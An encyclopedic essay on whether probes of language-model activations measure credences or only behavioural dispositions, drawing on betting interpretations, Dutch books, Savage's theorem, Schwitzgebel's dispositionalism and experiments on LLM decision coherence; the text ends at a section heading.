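# Whether probes of AI activations measure beliefs or only behavioural dispositions

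## What a probe reads, and what belief and disposition mean

A probe is a small statistical model that predicts a chosen fact from the numbers a neural network computes while processing an input. Researchers have trained probes to recover the grammar of a sentence and the positions of pieces in a board game. In the 2020s, several groups applied probes to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, hoping to find out what a model believes and how strongly. The text a model writes is a poor guide to what it believes, because it can produce a sentence for many reasons that have little to do with whether the sentence is true.

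Whether a probe could measure a belief depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that. Some hold that believing something is being prone to act and speak in certain ways. Others hold that it is having a certain kind of internal state, which may not show in behaviour. The same probe reading could therefore count as a measurement of belief on one view and only as evidence of it on another.

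### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in" as an example. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers, then passes the lists through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "Orleans" comes to depend on "New" as well. A small neural network then transforms each token's list separately. In models of this type, each layer adds its result to the list it received (*Shared Doubt*, 2026). The model uses the last token's list in the last layer to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. "Louisiana" should get a high probability here and "aardvark"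 a low one. The software picks a likely token, appends it to the prompt and runs the computation again.

These lists are the model's activations. They change with every prompt, unlike the model's weights, which are set during training and determine how the layers compute. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, has 28 layers, 2,048 numbers in each activation and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. A ten-token prompt therefore produces 280 activations. A probe can read any of them, but only one feeds directly into the prediction of the next token.

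A model's next-token probability measures how likely a word is to come next, which can differ from the model's confidence in what the sentence claims. After "The villain insists that New Orleans is in", a competent model might well favour "Texas" without being wrong about where New Orleans is. Sentence length and the frequency of particular tokens also affect these probabilities. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), this is why classifiers trained on activations are better signals of truthfulness.

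### Training a probe

To train a probe, a researcher collects inputs, gives each one a label, runs each through the model and records the activation at one layer and one token, often the last. The label is 1 or 0, for instance 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A linear probe then computes

readout = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the activation, w is a list of numbers of the same length, b is a single number, and w·h is the result of multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b to bring the readouts as close as possible to the labels, which are 0 or 1. For Qwen3-1.7B, training fits 2,049 numbers.

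Suppose an activation had only two entries, h = (2, 1), and training had produced w = (1, −1) and b = 0. Then w·h + b = 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) + 0 = 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73. The probe's only input is h; as Herrmann and Levinstein stress, it has no access to the prompt.

A probe has thousands of adjustable numbers, so it may only be fitting coincidences in its training set. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, checked for this by shuffling the labels at random and training new probes on them. The new probes did no better than chance, which suggests that the original ones had picked up a real relation between activations and labels. The control can't show what that relation is.

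The list w also defines a direction, and moving h along it raises the readout. When the labels are "true" and "false", researchers call w a truth direction. They can test such a direction by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model is running and checking whether its output changes. Bortoletto and colleagues compute their steering vectors by averaging the difference in activations between positive and negative examples of a behaviour. In the toy case, adding (1, −1) to h gives (3, 0) and raises the readout to about 0.95. This rise follows from the arithmetic and would occur even if the model never used the direction, so only a change in the model's output is evidence about what the model does with it.

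### The readout and the model's credence

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) gives the example of someone whose credence in rain today is 0.25, meaning they take the chance of rain to be one in four. The 0.73 above is an observer's estimate of how likely the researcher's label is to apply, given the activation, although it looks like a credence.

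Suppose the training set contains 100 statements whose activations lie close to (2, 1), and 73 of them are true. A probe output of 0.73 is then exactly right for the group, but the model may still treat each statement as settled and have no internal state that corresponds to 0.73. Now suppose the researcher randomly removes true statements throughout the training set, so that 27 of these 73 remain alongside the 27 false ones. A new probe trained on this set returns about 0.5 for the same activation because b has dropped from 0 to about −1, even though the model has not changed.

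Real training sets raise the same difficulty. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) is about probes that predict whether a model's answer is right. If the training questions are so easy that the model gets nearly all right, nearly every label is 1, and the probe never learns how uncertainty is represented in the activations.

Probabilities are calibrated when they agree with observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the statements with a probability of 0.7 turn out to be true. The first readout of 0.73 was calibrated, but that doesn't establish that it was the model's credence. An insurer's estimate that certain drivers have a 3% chance of an accident can also be well calibrated, and it need not be those drivers' own opinion. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes probes that recover a well-calibrated signal from a forecasting model whose stated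 probabilities are overconfident, and treats that signal as the model's internal confidence. The signal is useful whether or not that description is right, but calibration alone supports only the weaker claim that the activations contain the information. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) similarly argues that a model's stated confidence can be consistent with its error rate across a whole dataset and still misreport its uncertainty about a particular answer.

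*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly takes the disputed step of treating a calibrated probe's output as the probability that the model assigns to a proposition. The reason is practical, since a model's answers to direct questions change with the wording and context. This is a fair objection to relying on those answers, but it doesn't show that the probe's output is the probability the model itself assigns.

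Both numbers can occur in one claim. A probe could assign a 99% probability to the claim that a model's credence in rain is 60%. The 99% would express how strongly the activation supports the researcher's claim about the model, and the 60% would be the model's credence. Training such a probe requires examples labelled with credences, so the researcher must already have another way to find out those credences. Chalmers encounters the same obstacle when he remarks that probing suits belief-like attitudes and does not obviously extend to probabilities.

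One way around this is to calculate what the credence should be. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses hidden Markov models, artificial processes that move unseen among a few states and emit a symbol at each step. The mathematics of the process determines the probability of each state after any run of symbols. Linear probes trained on 1,000 positions learned to predict this whole distribution from a language model's activations, and they fitted 4,000 test positions better than probes trained on shuffled distributions did. The probes predict probabilities, and how well they fit is measured separately. But the probabilities they are trained to predict are those an ideal reasoner would assign, which the language model may or may not share.

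In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a model's degree of belief from its outputs rather than its activations. They treat it as a single hidden quantity that should let an observer predict the model's responses to new prompts. A probe trained with these inferred degrees of belief as labels would be learning to predict a summary of the model's behaviour.

### Three kinds of label

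Most researchers have no credences to use as labels, so they use labels that are easier to get. Suppose a model is routing a lorry, and the statement is "The bridge will carry ten tonnes". A researcher could train a probe to predict whether the statement is true according to engineers' tests, what the model will say when asked about the bridge, or whether the model will send the lorry across.

A probe's labels can describe the truth, the model's output, or a combination of the two. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) studies probes for whether a conclusion follows from its premises, which is closely related to truth. For output, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* found that the model's forecast was largely settled in its activations before it had written any reasoning. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026)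 uses separate probes for a model's belief about some feature and for its policy, meaning the choice it is about to make. The label in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) is whether the model's eventual answer will be correct, which depends on both the truth and the output.

A probe is trained only on activations and labels. If two labels assign the same 1s and 0s to every training example, the two training sets are identical, so the same fitting procedure returns the same w and b, and the two probes give the same readout on every activation. If the model answered truthfully about every bridge in the training set and drove accordingly, then a "truth probe" trained on those bridges is also an output probe and a choice probe, and its name reflects only what the researcher hoped to measure.

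Bortoletto and colleagues supply a case where one can watch the labels part. In one of their stories a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. They labelled the same stories twice, once from the character's point of view and once from that of an all-knowing observer. Where Noor sees the swap the two labels match, and stories of that kind alone could never have yielded two different probes. Stories in which she misses it pull the labels apart. The observer's label then turns out to be readable from the earliest layers, and Noor's only from the middle ones. (Noor's belief is a fact about a character in a story, so even this probe is some way from the model's own beliefs.)

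A probe sometimes cannot separate two labels even when they differ. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* points out one such case, a hidden Markov process called Mess3. The correct probabilities over its hidden states and the correct probabilities for its next symbol are linear functions of each other, so a linear probe cannot show which of the two the activations carry. In other settings, truth and the model's output diverge. One probe in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* was 89.8% accurate on trials where the model's own answers scored 50.0%.

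### Dispositions and stored beliefs

Claims about what a model will say or choose are claims about its dispositions. McKitrick's *The Metaphysics of Dispositions* (1999) explains the terms using the example of a glass. The glass's fragility is a disposition to shatter when struck. The shattering is the manifestation of that disposition, and the properties of the glass that cause it to shatter are the basis. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982) defined a basis more strictly, as the property that, together with the triggering condition, is causally sufficient for the manifestation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) adopts this definition as its starting point.

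A language model may likewise have a disposition to answer "yes" when someone asks whether the bridge will hold. The question is the condition, and the printed "yes" is the manifestation. The basis lies in the weights and in the activations they produce from the question. A probe reads those activations, which exist before the answer does. It may be reading part of the basis or a by-product that doesn't affect the answer.

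The word "dispositional" has another use that is easy to confuse with this one. Chalmers divides attitudes such as belief into occurrent ones, which are active at a given time, and dispositional ones, which are mostly inactive but can become active. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and that belief is dispositional. If someone is now judging that France has won more medals than Australia, that attitude is occurrent. In a neural network, roughly, the activations would encode occurrent attitudes and the weights would encode dispositional ones.

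"Dispositional" in this sense means stored. It does not imply that believing consists in being prone to behave in some way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) notes that someone who takes beliefs to be representations in memory can also distinguish dispositional from occurrent belief. On Chalmers's scheme, a probe reads occurrent attitudes, if it reads attitudes at all. Its readout for "Paris is the capital of France" concerns the model's state while it processes that sentence, and is only indirect evidence about what the weights store.

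### The question and four answers

The number a probe returns for a proposition could be the model's credence, a sign of a disposition to speak or choose, or only information that correlates with one of these. The right interpretation depends partly on experimental results and partly on which account of belief one accepts.

The betting interpretation equates a credence with a price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives the example of someone who thinks a restaurant is three times more likely to be open than closed. They should pay at most $0.75 for a bet that returns $1 if it is open and nothing if it is closed, so their credence that it is open is 0.75. On this interpretation, a probe that measures credences would have to recover prices of this kind.

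Broader dispositionalists take belief in a proposition to be a whole pattern of tendencies to assent to it, draw conclusions from it, rely on it in making plans, and show surprise if it proves false. Interpretationists hold a similar view, and attribute to a system whatever beliefs and desires best predict and make sense of its behaviour.

Representationalists and many functionalists identify a belief with an internal state that plays the right causal role. A probe might find such a state directly, and Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed criteria for judging whether it has.

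The last, deflationary answer is that probes have so far found information in the activations that correlates with truth or with the model's output, but that nobody has yet shown any of it to be what the model believes.

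## The view that a degree of belief is a disposition to bet

In *Truth and probability* (1931), an essay written in 1926, the British philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a person's beliefs by the odds at which they would bet. This differs from treating confidence as a feeling that is stronger for some propositions than for others, as people often do. Jackson, in *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, quotes Ramsey's rough formula for a degree of belief: "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it".

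*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook of decision theory, gives a good reason to understand credences partly through their effect on choices. If a credence were the intensity of a sensation, it would be a mystery why a rational person ought to have that sensation at full strength about every logical truth, or why it should respond to evidence and steer choices. If a credence is, at least in part, whatever steers choices in a certain way, its influence on choices is no longer a mystery, and one can assess a person's credences by looking at the choices they lead to.

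### Prices and Dutch books

The textbook compares credence with mass. A heavier lump of iron is harder to lift and sinks on a balance. The lump has no number inside it, but we can assign one by stipulating that it has a mass of 2 kg if it balances two copies of a standard kilogram. The betting interpretation replaces the standard kilogram with a unit bet, like the restaurant bet that returned $1 or nothing. An agent has credence x in A if and only if she would buy a unit bet on A at any price up to x and sell it at any price of x or more. The price is x because a bettor with credence x expects the bet to return x × 1 + (1 − x) × 0 = x on average.

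In *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) distinguish a version of this view that counts only actual betting from a more plausible one that counts dispositions to bet, so that someone who never gambles can still have credences. They also point out that Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician credited with the view alongside Ramsey, wavered over whether betting prices define credences or only measure them. Ramsey arguably held that they only measure them. The difference matters because if betting prices define credences, a probe can find nothing beyond dispositions to bet, whereas if they only measure credences, a probe could be another way to measure them.

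De Finetti published the first proof of a result that made the view attractive. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and an agent has credence 0.4 in A, 0.2 in B and 0.5 in "A or B". On the betting interpretation, she will buy a unit bet on A for 0.40 and one on B for 0.20, and sell a unit bet on "A or B" for 0.50. She has paid 0.60 and received 0.50. If A or B turns out true, she collects 1 on one of the bets she bought and pays 1 on the bet she sold. If neither is true, none of the bets pays out. She therefore loses 0.10 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

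De Finetti's theorem is that an agent's prices avoid every Dutch book if and only if some probability function fits them. The economist Isaiah Andrews turns this into a measure of incoherence in *Revealed Rationality* (2026):

L(p) = max over stakes b of [ min over states ω of Σ bᵢ(1ᵢ(ω) − p(Eᵢ)) ], where Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here p(Eᵢ) is the agent's price for event Eᵢ, 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if the event happens in state ω and 0 if it doesn't, and bᵢ is the opponent's stake, which is negative when the opponent sells. L(p) is the most that an opponent can be certain of winning per unit staked. In the example the opponent stakes a third on each bet, so L(p) is 0.10/3, or about 0.033. The smallest correction that would work also moves each credence by about 0.033, to 0.367, 0.167 and 0.533, so that the first two add up to the third.

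The agent in the example values the same prospect at 0.60 when she buys it in two pieces and at 0.50 when she sells it whole. This inconsistency is the fault in her credences, and the loss makes it easy to see. Gaining or losing money doesn't by itself show whether credences are rational. An eccentric might reward people for incoherent credences, for example, and that wouldn't make the credences rational.

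### From bets to preferences

Money is an imperfect measure of utility, because an extra pound matters less to someone who already has a lot. Daniel Bernoulli suggested in the eighteenth century that owning n units of money has a utility of log(n). Suppose this is true of an agent who has 1 unit of money and a credence of 0.5 in rain, and she is offered a bet that costs 0.40 and pays 1 if it rains. If she buys it, she will have 1.60 if it rains and 0.60 if it doesn't. Since log(1.6) is about 0.47 and log(0.6) about −0.51, the expected utility of buying is 0.5 × 0.47 + 0.5 × (−0.51) = −0.02. Keeping her money has a utility of log(1) = 0, so she refuses a bet that the betting interpretation requires her to accept.

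Her highest buying price is about 0.38 and, by the same calculation, her lowest selling price is about 0.62. There is no single price at which she would both buy and sell, and neither of these prices is her credence.

Smaller bets help. If the prize is 0.01 instead of 1, she will pay about 49.9% of it, which is close enough for most purposes. A more thorough reply makes the prizes units of utility, as Jackson does in stating the view. But then the experimenter must know how much the agent wants various things, and the agent's choices depend on both her wants and her beliefs.

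Ramsey's answer was to recover both from the whole pattern of her preferences. Leonard Savage gave the idea its standard form in 1954. Savage's theorem concerns acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. If an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, there are a probability function P and a utility function u such that she prefers act f to act g exactly when

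Σ P(s)u(f(s)) > Σ P(s)u(g(s)), summing over the states s.

One of the axioms requires that someone who prefers f to g and g to h also prefers f to h. An agent's probabilities can be worked out from her preferences. For example, she might choose between a prize if it rains and the same prize if two tosses of a coin she considers fair both land heads. If she wants the prize and picks rain, her credence in rain is above 0.25, however much she wants it. Other combinations of tosses narrow the range further.

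The most radical use of such theorems is to identify having a credence with having preferences that fit the formula. Ramsey's 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* moves some way towards this by treating subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. But real people's preferences often break the axioms, and even when they don't, different pairs of credences and utilities can sometimes fit the same choices. In an example Jackson borrows from Meacham and Weisberg, many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would sooner leave the room than brush one off the desk.

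### Offers that change the belief

Ramsey also noticed that, however good the prize, proposing a bet can alter the opinion it is supposed to measure, just as introducing an electric charge to measure a field can disturb the field. Someone who is confident of falling asleep tonight may lie awake if she has bet money on it. Someone who is almost certain that he will buy no bets today shouldn't pay even 0.10 for a unit bet on that proposition, because buying the bet would make the proposition false. A bookmaker's offer can also be a sign that the bookmaker knows something the bettor doesn't.

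Rabinowicz and Eriksson call this interference. Roughly, on their account, an agent will accept a bet on A when its price, as a share of the prize, is no higher than

P(if she bet on A, A would be true | she has an opportunity to bet on A).

The price a person will pay for a bet on A matches her credence in A only if being offered the bet gives her no evidence about A and betting doesn't affect whether A is true. Bradley and Leitgeb (2006) replied that cases where the offer changes her mind are harmless, since the price still matches her credence after the offer. Rabinowicz and Eriksson answer that the purpose was to find out her credence before the offer. I think they are right, and that any method of measurement should likewise find out what was there before the measurement.

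A cleverer defence is that the disposition to bet is finkish, meaning that the condition that should trigger it also removes it. A wire can be disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it, even though a circuit-breaker would cut the current at the first touch. Perhaps the agent is likewise disposed to bet at her true credence, but the offer of a bet removes the disposition. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find this attractive but odd, because circuit-breakers are exceptions, while offers could in principle interfere with the disposition for any proposition. If the disposition hardly ever shows itself, betting loses its original advantage, which was that people could observe it.

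Interference is probably negligible for a bet on a distant coin toss, offered by a machine with no inside information. Such a bet is good enough for measuring credences, but a definition of credence also has to cover the sleeper.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek raised a more basic objection in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). Their best-known example, which Jackson quotes, is a Zen monk who has credences but no preferences. He looks across a valley and believes that the mountain he sees is Everest, not K2. He isn't disposed to bet on this, because he doesn't care whether he wins.

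We can't explain what the monk's credence consists in by identifying it with the price he would pay if he cared only about money, because we have to stipulate that his beliefs stay the same before we can say how he would bet. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses an imaginary counterpart of this kind, who has the same beliefs but desires only wealth, to rescue the Dutch book argument, and thecounterpart may work for that purpose.

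Eriksson and Hájek preferred to treat degree of belief as a primitive notion, though Jackson reports that Hájek has since given up this position. Anyone who holds it still has to explain why a credence is 0.2 and not 0.3. De Finetti also suggested a way to do this without bets, which starts from comparisons, such as being more confident of sun than of rain. If the comparisons satisfy six conditions, exactly one probability function puts the propositions in the same order. The monk could have credences in this sense, but the sixth condition is so complicated that many philosophers doubt that having credences requires it.

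### Testing a model without paying it

As with the monk, nobody knows whether a language model wants anything an experimenter could offer. Experiments on people usually assume that they prefer more money to less. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that any such assumption is hard to justify for a language model, and that rewards are difficult to make credible in a simulation. An offer can also interfere more directly with a model than with a person, because its text becomes part of the prompt and can affect every activation computed after it.

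Their solution is to look for patterns that must hold whatever the model wants. Suppose a model has to choose between diagnosing a disease (a₁) and ruling it out (a₂), and its credence in the disease is p. The difference in expected utility between the two is

p × [u(a₁, ill) − u(a₂, ill)] + (1 − p) × [u(a₁, well) − u(a₂, well)].

This is a straight line in p. Whatever the four utilities are, the case for one action over the other can only rise, only fall or stay level as p increases. If the stated probability is the model's credence, the share of "ill" diagnoses should therefore never go up and then down as the stated probability rises. (The test allows for random noise in the choices and for some kinds of attitude to risk.)

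Yamin and colleagues applied this and three other tests to GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout. The four diagnostic tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children, with 200 cases each and five repetitions. The models stated a probability in one context and chose in another whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer, so that neither answer could influence the other.

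On the choice between yes and no, 15 of the 16 pairings of model and task showed no significant violation. The exception was Llama-4 on diabetes, where half the comparisons were violations. Violations were more common for deferral, occurring in up to a third of comparisons, although GPT-5 with high reasoning had none.

Another test checks whether the stated probability contains everything about the patient's condition that the model acts on. If it does, learning whether the patient was really ill should not help an observer who already knows the stated probability to predict the model's action. Learning the true condition improved the predictions in all 16 pairings, by 0.2% for GPT-5 with high reasoning on diabetes and by 22.8% for DeepSeek on fever, for example.

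The gains usually shrank when the observer also had the clinical evidence. They remained significant in 12 pairings, but I put little weight on those results.

The models never saw the true condition, so their choices can be related to it only through the evidence they saw. A predictor that made full use of that evidence would not improve if it were also given the diagnosis.

The two remaining tests concern the stated probabilities themselves. Telling a model that its score will depend on squared or absolute error should not change its credence. The shift was about as large as the ordinary variation between repetitions for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, but more than twice as large for Llama-4, at about 0.22. The second test checked whether a model's probabilities for subgroups of patients averaged out to its overall probability, and all the models were less coherent than a statistical baseline. Models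 that did well on this second test were not reliably the ones whose choices fitted their stated probabilities, so coherence in a model's stated probabilities is not a reliable sign that they guide its choices.

Tests like these can show that a set of numbers aren't credences, but passing them doesn't establish that they are. Yamin and colleagues point out that an agent that acts at random and reports random probabilities would pass the test about the patient's true condition. Their results suggest that a model's stated confidence is often a fair guide to its choices, but that anyone relying on it needs to check that this holds for the particular model and task.

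### Dutch books and money pumps against models

If a model's choices are too disorderly, no credences will fit them. Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that this is unavoidable for systems that choose words by their probability. Suppose a model is undecided between three hypotheses about two incompatible propositions:

| Weight | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of "A or B" |
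|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

A model that always gives its most likely answer will, when asked in separate conversations, put A at 30%, B at 40% and "A or B" at 30%. The last answer is 30% because two hypotheses that imply that figure have a combined weight of 0.6. Goldstein then imagines a casino where bets pay $100. The model buys the bet on A for $30 and the bet on B for $40, sells the bet on "A or B" for $30, and loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same doubts would average the hypotheses and give 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which are coherent.

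A similar construction gives cyclic preferences, in which the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. The arithmetic is the same as in an election where one majority prefers the first candidate to the second, another prefers the second to the third, and another prefers the third to the first. Gustafsson (2022) explains how to exploit such preferences with a money pump. The victim trades around the cycle and pays a small fee to get back to its original option, so it ends up with the same option and less money.

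Goldstein's probabilities are invented, so the argument shows how incoherence can arise but not how often it does. It also assumes that an uncertain model spreads its probability across several competing answers. A model could instead put nearly all of its probability on "21%". Goldstein replies that training discourages such extreme predictions, which makes this unlikely but does not rule it out. Goldstein also accepts that the problem is smaller within a single conversation, because the model can take its earlier answers into account.

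Experiments on whether language models choose coherently have had mixed results. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 and found that their choices were generally transitive, with violations only in the versions tuned for chat or for following instructions. Among the other studies Andrews surveys, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) used Dutch books and money pumps to directly exploit some models' incoherent probabilities and cyclic preferences. Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility, but fewer when models did more reasoning before answering. Andrews proposes evaluating and training models with measures such as L(p), which would require no correct answers and no payment. He also notes that no one seems to have tested whether a single set of beliefs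 and desires fits a model's choices among portfolios of bets, which is the closest practical equivalent of Savage's theorem.

For a strict follower of Savage, a model with cyclic preferences has no credences for a probe to measure. Goldstein considers this too strict, because human preferences may also be cyclic, and a credence function that fits most of an agent's choices may be enough. Credences may also belong to a conversation and not to the model as a whole. That would suit probes reasonably well, because an activation always comes from one context.

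### A probe on the betting view

Suppose a probe of the lorry-routing model returns 0.73 for "The bridge will carry ten tonnes". A researcher varies how bad a detour or a collapse would be, and finds that the model's choices fit a credence of 0.6. If credences are dispositions to bet, the model's credence is 0.6 and the probe is wrong by 0.13, because no fact beyond those dispositions could make 0.73 the model's real credence.

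If the probe had returned 0.6, it would have been right, but only as evidence. A dealer who knows the density of iron can work out a lump's mass from its size, and the estimate is good because somebody once checked the relation on a balance. A probe needs the same kind of check against choices, and labels that record which statements are true don't supply it. Nor is it enough for the readouts to be coherent. Readouts of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 for A, B and "A or B" could be somebody's betting prices, but it takes the model's own choices to show that they are the model's. (Smolin and Wilder's hidden quantity, inferred from a model's responses, fits more naturally with a broader view of dispositions.)

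Someone who thinks that bets only measure credences can give probes a larger role. A probe might be the better instrument when offering the model a bet would change its state, because probing involves no offer. But trusting the probe in such cases means accepting that the model has a credence its betting would not accurately reflect, and therefore giving up the view that the credence is the disposition to bet.

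## The view that belief is a broad pattern of dispositions

Betting is only one of the things people do because of what they believe. Someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will skate warily, shudder, picture what could go wrong and warn other skaters. The example comes from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who in 1949 described believing as a tendency to do and feel things like these. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), by the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, developed Ryle's short remarks into a full account.

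### Matching a profile

Schwitzgebel's main example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who believes this will tend to say so if asked, to go to the fridge when she wants a beer, and to offer one to a thirsty guest. She will also tend to conclude that there is beer in the house, and to feel surprised if she opens the fridge and finds none. Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster of tendencies a dispositional stereotype, or profile, and on his account, to believe something is to match its profile closely enough. The profile includes behavioural dispositions, such as offering the beer, cognitive ones, such as drawing the conclusion about the house, and phenomenal ones, which are dispositions to have conscious experiences such as surprise.

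He thinks of personality traits in the same way. Being hot-tempered is just being disposed to get angry at small provocations, to calm down slowly, and so on. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief, and how closely a person's dispositions must match the pattern depends on why someone wants to know.

People can also believe something and fail to act on it. Joe, who is stingy, may keep quiet about his beer when guests arrive. He can still believe it is there, because he fits the rest of the profile and will go to the fridge once they leave. If he denied having any beer without such a motive, we would expect him to depart from the profile in other ways too, perhaps by going out to buy some. Similarly, the Zen monk will never bet that the mountain is Everest, but he may still think "that's Everest" and conclude that he is looking at the highest mountain in the world.

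On this view, a credence is a particular kind of partial match to the pattern. If Joe's degree of belief is only about 0.75, he will hedge when he talks about the beer, say "let me check" before promising a guest anything, and be less surprised to find the beer gone.

### Between believing and not believing

Other partial matches don't involve uncertainty. In one example, Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. Over lunch she sincerely denies it and criticises a friend whose daughter takes drugs. But when her son comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid and suspicious, and she sees through his excuses. Schwitzgebel thinks she is in between believing and not believing that he smokes marijuana.

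Geraldine is confident at lunch and confident of the opposite at two in the morning, so it would be a mistake to give her a credence of 0.6. Someone with that credence in the result of an election is hesitant about it whenever the subject comes up. According to Schwitzgebel, once we have described how Geraldine is disposed to think, feel and act in each situation, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

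How we should describe an in-between case sometimes depends on why we are asking. Ellen, who studied Spanish at school, will readily agree that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly uses words like "anarquista" as masculine when she is talking about a man. We can fairly say that she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate about it, but saying so would be misleading if we wanted to know how many mistakes she makes.

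### Aliens and language models

Schwitzgebel defends the account in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* (2025) with a story about an alien. The alien sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees on our internet and recoils in horror. It would never buy a pair except as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who wears them. Its inner feelings and inferences are also like those of a person who finds the dungarees hideous, but the machinery that produces them is as different as possible from a human brain. Schwitzgebel expects most people to say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous. He then describes a creature with machinery like ours that has no tendency to avoid, criticise or dislike the dungarees. It seems wrong to say that this creature believes they are hideous.

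He also gives a practical reason not to reserve "belief" for creatures built like us. If we called the alien's state "schmelief", we would soon want a third word for what the two states have in common, since that is what we use to predict how a friend will react to a birthday present. The third word would serve nearly all the purposes that "belief" serves now.

The story is persuasive partly because Schwitzgebel stipulates that the alien has experiences like ours, which we can't do for a language model. He therefore introduces "belief\*", a state that requires the right behavioural and cognitive dispositions but no consciousness. A model believes\* a proposition if it consistently asserts the proposition when asked, relies on it when it bears on other questions, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and rarely contradicts it or claims not to know. These tendencies must also be fairly stable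 until new evidence arrives.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel judged that language models met this standard for common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but not in general. When he asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then listed the elements and changed its answer to cobalt. That model is long out of date, and each new model has to be judged afresh.

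### Interpretationism

Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, also describe belief without referring to a system's internal mechanisms. Goldstein and Lederman (2025) applied interpretationism to language models. In their formulation, which Smolin and Wilder quote, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well.

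The rationality condition is essential. As Wilder points out in a blog post, a system such as a clock can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. Any behaviour can also look reasonable if we suppose strange enough beliefs and desires. If the lorry-routing model sends a lorry across the bridge, it may believe the bridge will hold and want the delivery to arrive, or it may believe the bridge will collapse and want the lorry in the river. To choose between these explanations, we need some idea of what a sensible agent in its position would believe and want.

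This condition is looser than Savage's requirement that preferences satisfy a set of axioms, because "sufficiently well" allows for mistakes. Unlike Schwitzgebel's full account, it doesn't require conscious experience, so an interpretationist could attribute an ordinary belief to a model that Schwitzgebel would say only believes\* something.

### What a probe can find

Schwitzgebel explicitly excludes neural states and low-level architecture from the facts that make up a belief. He isn't writing about probes, but activations fall into the excluded category, so on his view a probe can measure at most the basis of a belief, which is the internal state that explains why the model has the pattern of dispositions.

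Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, compares belief to extraversion. If every extravert turned out to have an internal switch set to "E", reading the switch would be a quick way to identify extraverts, but being an extravert would still consist in being outgoing. If we found the switch set to "E" in someone who had happily avoided company all her life, we would stop relying on the switch.

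Similarly, suppose a probe returns 0.1 for "The bridge will carry ten tonnes", but the model says that the bridge will hold, routes lorries over it, schedules later deliveries on the assumption that they got across, and treats a report of a collapse as surprising. On either of these views, the model believes, or at least believes\*, that the bridge will hold, and the 0.1 is not its credence.

It is less serious if the probe conflicts with only one kind of behaviour. A model might have learned in training to answer every safety question with "I can't be sure", while the routes and schedules it plans all depend on the bridge. A high readout would then be a better guide to the whole pattern than the model's own answer. Schwitzgebel similarly criticises psychologists' questionnaires, which record what people say about their values and can miss how they live. A probe trained to predict a model's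 answers has the same weakness.

Probes may also help assess the cognitive part of the profile. One condition for belief\* is that the model will often express a relevant conclusion or enter a state that makes it likely to do so later. A probe might detect such a state before any text appears, but the state would count towards belief\* only because of what it leads the model to do.

In-between cases are harder to identify with a probe, because it always returns a number. A readout of 0.5 might come from a model that is unsure about the bridge in every context, or from one that resembles Geraldine. To tell them apart, researchers would need to take readouts in many contexts and compare them with what the model does in each.

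### One number for sixteen outputs
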